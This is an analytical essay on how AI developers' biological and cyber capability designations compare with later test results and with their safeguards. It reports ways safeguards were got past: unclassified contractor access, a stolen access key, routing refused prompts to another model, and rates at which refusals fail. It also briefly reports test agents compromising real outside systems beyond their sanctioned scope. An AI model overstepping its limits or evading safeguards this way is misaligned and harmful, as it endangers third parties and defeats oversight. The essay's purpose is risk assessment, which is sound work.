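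Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its next release. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the general version has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to the other version.

### OpenAI after ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI still described the next model it designated, GPT-5, as "on the cusp" of High, so that designation did not confirm its judgment of ChatGPT Agent. The company gave later models the same designation.

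Outside testing shows how much OpenAI's models improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations on 26 June 2026. The organization had also tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025:

| Test | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 46.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | About 60% |
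| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | About 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The versions of the tests may differ slightly, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

The model was also good at practical computer work. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions averaged 82% of the originals' performance. Its helpful-only version set a record on a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, although the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused that task.

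SecureBio's own scientists concluded that the model gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgment and perspective. Anthropic's reviewers found something close to this in Mythos 5, which suggests that the two companies' leading models had reached a similar stage, where they helped experts a good deal but did not replace them.

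These results suggest that the 2025 designations were not a false alarm about where the technology was heading, but they do not show whether ChatGPT Agent could have helped a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI defines High by what a novice can do, while SecureBio tested the model itself and the judgment of experts. SecureBio does not say in its summary whether GPT-5.6 Sol is above or below any of OpenAI's thresholds.

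SecureBio also checked the safeguards after the limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Failing to refuse a test question is not the same as giving useful help with a weapon, but a third of high-risk questions is a lot to let through if a designation is supposed to bring strong protections.

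## What followed when OpenAI took the same step for cyberattack capability?

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As with ChatGPT Agent in biology, this was a precaution. Ten months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

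Cyberattack ability is much easier to test than biological ability, because a tester can build a realistic network and see whether a model can break in. Such tests later confirmed OpenAI's suspicion for newer models, but GPT-5.3-Codex did poorly on the hardest ones it took.

### From below High to "cannot rule out"

In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent could not complete either of OpenAI's two simulated attacks unless testers gave it part of the solution, and OpenAI placed it below High for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI also placed GPT-5-Codex below High, although that model was stronger than its predecessors. In November, OpenAI warned in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", the phrase it had used about biology nine months earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, from December, calls GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable"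 in cybersecurity but still places it below High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) closely matches the wording of the ChatGPT Agent card. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but could not "rule out the possibility". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Unlike the biological threshold, this definition mentions neither novices nor a baseline.

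OpenAI relied on three tests, each with a "canary threshold" that serves as a warning sign. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench (real flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

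OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three evaluations is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so they could rule out High capability but not confirm it, like most of the biological tests in 2025.

OpenAI had uneven evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, unlike GPT-5.2-Codex, had reached the High threshold. It had kept the older model below High because that model was not consistent enough, and it used CVE-Bench to test consistency. The two models' CVE-Bench scores differ by three percentage points, or about one of the 34 challenges that OpenAI ran. With three attempts at each challenge, luck could easily produce that gap. The gain on simulated networks was larger, but a model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 tries. OpenAI also conceded that these networks lacked the defenses and monitoring of a hardened target, the kind mentioned in its definition of High.

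The security lab Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded on 86% of attempts at separate network-attack tasks, but it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage operation. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture", which seems right given those results. OpenAI nevertheless kept applying the precaution, and says GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to get the High protections for cybersecurity.

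### The first networks fall

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the takeover, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

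AISI also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on The Last Ones, and it never finished. It averaged at most 16 of the 32 steps, because the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate whole attacks on hardened networks, although AISI gave it only five runs with the full computing budget. The result is weaker evidence on the other route to High, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

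OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up, also completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today dates AISI's report on the model to 30 April. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's only other network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower, so the name Mythos Preview covered two versions with quite different levels of ability.

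These tests were now close to saturation, as the biological ones had been a year earlier. Mythos Preview also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's separate set of short exercises on every attempt. But AISI could build harder networks, and it had results from one before the end of the year.

### From a precaution to a finding

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that "we now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", whereas OpenAI had earlier written only that Astra "might reach" this level. OpenAI had not made such a positive finding about GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity or ChatGPT Agent in biology.

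A model is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision partly on work by experts, who had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence that the capability is present, because the targets were real software and it was clear whether the attacks worked.

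OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and initially limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Irregular, an outside lab, provides the best comparison over time because it used CyScenarioBench throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on this test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The test may have changed somewhat between rounds, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 59%. GPT-6 Astra still solved none of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's other main test, which uses real software and hardware.

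### The hardened network

On 1 December, AISI published its own test of the Astra models, using a new network called Zero Energy that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, and AISI did not plant any route to a successful attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

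GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, but even that would be very high for a network without a planted weakness.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarizes the conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack:

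- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
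- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important of these, because a model that works for many hours gives a security team many chances to notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The five-hour figure in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably refers to one of the faster runs. The configuration error also matters, since it means the test did not cover a complete attack from the outside. But it does not explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, if all three had the same advantage.

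The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating but doesn't prove it. Given only a goal, the models found their own way through a hardened network, which is close to the second part of the definition. But one small network without defenders is limited evidence about hardened targets in general.

### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on what counts as a demonstration.

| Event | Date | Time since the designation |
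|---|---|---|
| OpenAI designates GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution | 5 February 2026 | – |
| Mythos Preview completes a weakly defended network | April | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.5 completes the same network | By 30 April | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold | 1 September | Just under 7 months |
| AISI reports that both Astra models took over a hardened network | 1 December | Almost 10 months |

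The April results came from an unhardened network, so they do not demonstrate the capability that OpenAI's definition of High requires. The September finding does, but it concerns a higher level, so some model may well have reached High earlier, perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The ten-month figure also includes the time AISI took to build and run a harder test, by which point GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months. Seven months is therefore a better estimate of the longest that OpenAI's precaution could have preceded the capability, and ten months is a better estimate of how long outsiders waited for independent confirmation on a hardened network.

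These lags run from a label on one model to a demonstration by another. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability OpenAI suspected, and the results from Irregular and AISI suggest that the model probably lacked at least part of that ability. A precautionary label can therefore come months before another model demonstrates the ability and still be wrong about the labeled model.

It is also doubtful how much the label itself predicted. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about

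$$2^{7/4.7}\approx 2.8$$

times as long after seven months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend. OpenAI could have designated a model that was well short of the threshold and still have seen a successor pass it within the year. Someone who had followed the trend and ignored the designation would have expected much the same thing. And this is a single sequence of events, which can show that a demonstration sometimes follows a precaution but not how often.

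Success in a test also does not show when real harm will begin. Skeptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, but its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, so the rise is not evidence of what the most capable models can do.

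### Why biology may not follow the same course

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, and a tester can watch it succeed. A biological attack requires someone to do laboratory work, and the Active Site trial showed how often novices fail at it even with AI. The two fields' thresholds also refer to different things. AISI measured what the models could do alone. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, which is what OpenAI's biological threshold is about.

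Feedback is also much slower in biology. A model attacking a simulated network can see that an attempt has failed and try again at once, whereas a contaminated cell culture can set a novice back by days. Slower feedback also makes tests more expensive to run. At the median cost of $168 a run, AISI's 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000, not counting the cost of building the network, while the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

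Security researchers can test a model's cyberattack capability by using it to attack a copy of a real system. The most realistic test of biological capability would be to make a weapon with the model's help, which is forbidden.

Simulated attacks also carry some risk. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In one case, agents in an OpenAI test compromised another organization's systems, and the company paused some of its training for two weeks. AISI reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent in one of its own tests and has since changed its security. These accidents make cyber testing harder, but testers can still make a simulated attack much safer than a weapons experiment by isolating the network.

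The lag in biology could therefore be much longer, and a public demonstration might never come even if a model has the ability. Sixteen months after designating Opus 4, Anthropic was still not sure whether its much stronger successors had passed the threshold for known weapons. Sixteen months without a demonstration would be good evidence in cybersecurity that the suspicion was wrong, but it is weaker evidence in biology because few people have run a test that could have settled the matter.

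## How should designations count when offence and defence are compared?

The release of Claude Opus 4 should count on both sides of a comparison between how much AI helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Anthropic reported that the model might significantly help a novice make a weapon, which would be a gain for attackers. On the same day, it switched on protections against that kind of help. A researcher who counts only the suspected ability or only the protections will see 2025 as a year of progress for just one side. The two should not cancel out either, because the suspected ability belongs to the underlying model, while the protections belong to the product that people can use.

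### What the designations switched on

The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger from a model would come from help with slow processes, over many conversations. An attacker would therefore need a method that keeps working, so the protections described in Anthropic's ASL-3 report focus on preventing universal jailbreaks rather than hiding every dangerous fact.

The main defense is the set of classifiers that Anthropic first tried on Sonnet 3.7. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those that are prohibited, those that are relevant to weapons but permissible, and those that are clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each and taught the classifiers to block only the prohibited uses. Slower monitoring systems perform better than the classifiers, but they search conversations afterward and so cannot stop an answer before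 the user sees it.

Besides running its bounty program, Anthropic works with security firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When it learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks, partly by training them on many model-written variations of the attack.

More than 100 new security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers. Besides the two-person rule and the limits on outgoing data, Anthropic stopped staff computers from running unapproved software. 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by insiders who already have access to the systems that run the weights.

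OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT Agent have a similar design. According to Teran's article for NTI, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, OpenAI also concluded that an attacker would need weeks or months of help. OpenAI divides biological content into red, yellow and green. It blocks red content, which has no legitimate purpose, and usually gives only general answers on yellow content, which could serve research or an attack. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added automated monitors that check conversations about biology. Automated systems and human reviewers look for violations, and OpenAI can respond by suspending an account or, in extreme cases, contacting the police. Another team fixes weaknesses as they are found.

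Some of the defensive effect spread beyond the two models. Anthropic wrote in the announcement of its 2026 policy that some other companies had since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons.

### From lack of ability to strength of safeguards

Stein-Perlman pointed out that with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI began to base its argument for safety in biology on safeguards instead of the model's lack of ability. Anthropic made the same change with Opus 4. After that, test scores alone could no longer show how much attackers gained from a model's release, because the gain also depended on how well the safeguards held.

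A simple formula makes this clearer. It is an original simplification, not one that either company uses:

$$\text{expected gain for attackers}=p\times q\times g$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model is above the capability threshold, $q$ is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards or steals the model, and $g$ is how much more an above-threshold model would help an attacker than the best unprotected alternative would. If, for illustration, $p$ is 20% and $q$ is 10%, the expected gain is 2% of what attackers would gain from an unprotected model known to be above the threshold. A designation is evidence only about $p$, and that evidence is often weak.

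OpenAI published figures relevant to $q$. Its refusal training prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and its monitor caught 84% in a third. If the two layers failed independently, between about 0.5% and 2% of dangerous requests would get past both. At the higher rate, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of getting an answer after about 36 attempts. Skilled attackers would do better, since they can look for prompts that defeat both layers. Suspending accounts should make repeated attempts harder, but Stein-Perlman doubted that it would work, because users can open new ones.

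Outside testers from AISI and the research group FAR.AI found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's safeguards before its release, and OpenAI fixed them. These fixes don't show how hard it would be to find another weakness.

Anthropic's standard requires its safeguards to stop attackers from consistently getting information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Unlike the fixed 2023 baseline of CBRN-3, this baseline included rival companies' models by 2025. If those models already offer as much help, $g$ is small even if $p$ is close to 1.

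### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its classifiers on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

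Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in CB-1, who have only basic training. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of the other 440. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses.

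This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less reassuring about the red-teaming ones. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions, and Anthropic read only a small sample of those conversations. If a random sample of 30 shows no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain it, at the 95% confidence level. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognizing harmful conversations.

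Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the lapse had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) agrees that long conversations are more dangerous, but argues that an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of a plan, which a single exchange could supply. Who is right depends on how many obstacles the attacker still faces, so Anthropic's argument is stronger for novices, who face many, than for experts.

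The absence of misuse is also almost no evidence about what the models could have done. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon (an invented figure), a group of 50,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such person. We should therefore expect to find no misuse whether or not the models were dangerous.

The lapse is much better evidence about the safeguards. Considering only the classifiers, $q$ was close to 1 for contractors, although Anthropic had nominally protected the models since May 2025. With the earlier figures, an attacker in that group would expect 20% of the full gain, ten times as much as one who had to get past the classifiers. Anthropic thought the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. He suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a way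 around them rather than a jailbreak.

A second incident, in April 2026, supports Mowshowitz. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of the problem. Mowshowitz also notes that AISI seems much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks, which suggests the company's own searches miss some.

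### Five biological cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, is the company's most direct evidence of how people with relevant expertise use its models. It describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | Model | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
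|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Not named | Blocked the original grant-writing requests | Later, editing of research documents and code for the platform |
| Avian influenza | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Did not stop the work on these less protected models | Planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Allowed the request | A complete draft grant application in about an hour |
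| Animal venoms | Not named | Allowed most of the work | Help with a database and a design tool |
| Toxins | Not named | Allowed most of the work | Help with computational redesign and progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes "several potential plots" but reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people prepare for a natural outbreak or cause a deliberate one.

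Some details are suspicious. The chikungunya project was described as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the proteins vague in official progress reports. But a state program may have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Hiding a location is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in these countries, so a scientist with harmless aims would have to hide it too.

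Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attacker would make the work look legitimate, and that researchers may not know what their work is for. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof that the work is harmless, but such an explanation isn't evidence of guilt either, since innocent scientists would give the same one.

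We can learn even less about uplift from these cases, because nobody knows how the same researchers would have done without Claude. For the influenza project, Anthropic estimated that the help was limited and mainly clerical. The orthopoxvirus application is more impressive, since Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. But the draft may not be good just because it was written quickly, and writing a proposal is a small part of a research program. The users were also working scientists, several in well-equipped institutions. The 2025 designations were based on thresholds that concern novices, so these cases can neither confirm nor refute the designations.

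Anthropic's cases are not a representative sample either, because it chose the most notable ones. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases are more informative about safeguards. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) best fits the original chikungunya requests. Even there, the people running the platform regained access within days of Anthropic's ban. They also built a system that sent prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. This supports Stein-Perlman's doubts about banning users, and it shows why $g$ depends on the best alternative, since strong safeguards on one company's model may only send an attacker to another company.

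In the influenza case, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic credits its classifiers with pushing the researcher toward weaker models, and the switch from one less protected model to another fits that explanation. This was a defensive success if the stronger models would have helped the researcher more. Anthropic had placed both of the models the researcher used below its danger threshold.

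The classifiers let the other three cases through mostly because Anthropic had designed them to block help with known weapons, not all research that might be misused. The orthopoxvirus proposal, for instance, was about weakening a virus. Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions and that the most advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to vetted users.

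### How to record a designation

Researchers who compare attackers and defenders need a consistent way to enter these events. The method below is an original proposal. Each entry covers one model and one capability threshold, and gives one of three results:

- *Ruled out*: the developer published tests and concluded from them that the model was below the threshold.
- *Not ruled out*: the developer could not reach that conclusion, or treated the model as above the threshold by default.
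- *Demonstrated*: someone showed the ability that the threshold describes, and not merely a high score on a stand-in.

If a developer published no tests, the result stays blank, because the absence of published tests does not rule out a capability. Anthropic's 2026 decisions to treat models "as having" CB-1 capabilities count as "not ruled out".

The date of a designation needs special care. It marks when the developer lost its assurance that a model was safe, not when the model became dangerous. Let $T$ be the date on which a company's best model first crossed the threshold. Then

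$$t_{\text{last ruled out}}<T\le t_{\text{first demonstrated}}$$

provided that the last "ruled out" was correct. The date of the designation does not appear in the formula at all. For Anthropic and CBRN-3, the last date on which the company had ruled out the danger for its best model was in February 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nobody has demonstrated the ability since, so there is no upper limit. The crossing may have come before Opus 4, in a version that Anthropic never released, or with Opus 4 or a later model. It may not have come yet.

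OpenAI's cybersecurity designation shows how an entry can become more precise. OpenAI last ruled out that a model had crossed the threshold in December 2025, with GPT-5.2-Codex, and first found that one had on 1 September 2026, with Astra. The crossing therefore happened sometime in those nine months or so. A researcher who enters 5 February, the date of the precautionary designation, would be choosing that day only because it was when OpenAI became unsure.

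Each entry should also quote the threshold and its baseline, because the same model can be far below one threshold and close to another. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. That statement concerns experts. As of February, Anthropic had still not ruled out that Opus 4 could significantly help novices, so an entry that recorded only "well below the threshold" would mislead readers into thinking Anthropic had cleared the model. If a company rewrites a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, the old entry should stay and the new definition should get its own entry.

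Safeguards belong in a separate log that records when each one started, which users and topics it covers, and any gaps found later. The contractor lapse would change entries in this log going back to May 2025, but it would not affect any entry about capability. If one score combined safeguards and capability, a reader could not tell whether a change came from a more dangerous model or a broken safeguard.

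Designations should never be counted as attacks. Of the models that developers described in 2025, two had the result "not ruled out" by the end of July, and seven had it by the end of November. Most of the additions were equals or successors of models that the companies had already failed to clear, so the increase does not mean that attackers became three and a half times as dangerous. By contrast, a count of attacks should include the case described in Anthropic's September publication, in which a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude in its operations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

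A researcher who needs a number for the comparison can use the formula $p\times q\times g$, but should calculate it once with $p$ at 0 and once with $p$ at 1. If the conclusion changes, it depends on a capability that nobody has demonstrated, and the researcher should tell readers that.

### Three entries worked through

The entries for Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent would look like this:

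| | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
| Threshold | CBRN-3 | CBRN-3 | High, biology and chemistry |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 |
| Result | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Main evidence | Planning uplift of 1.70, but both virology scores above the rule-out line | Planning uplift of 2.53, and one virology score above the rule-in line | Most scores close to o3's, but better at literature search |
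| Later demonstration | None | None | None |
| Safeguard log | ASL-2 | ASL-3, but no classifiers on contractor traffic until April 2026 | Refusal training, monitoring, account bans and rapid fixes |

Opus 4 would have a second entry for the ASL-4 threshold, and ChatGPT Agent would have one for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, both with the result "ruled out". These entries matter for a comparison that includes state weapons programs, where the 2025 evidence pointed to little additional danger.

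The entry for ChatGPT Agent should note that the lower limit on the crossing date is doubtful because it depends on OpenAI's decision in April to keep o3 below High. A researcher who doubts that decision should move the limit back to an earlier model.

Sonnet 4's entry deserves as much scrutiny as the other two, even though it looks like the safest of the three models. If there were a 3% chance that Anthropic was wrong to clear it, and attackers could use it without serious obstacles, their expected gain from it would be 3% of $g$. The expected gain would be 2% of $g$ for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous and safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten. These figures are invented, and $g$ may well be smaller for a weaker model. Still, a mistaken "ruled out" leaves a dangerous model with only ordinary protections, and Sonnet 4 is the only one of the three that Anthropic names in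 its five biological cases.
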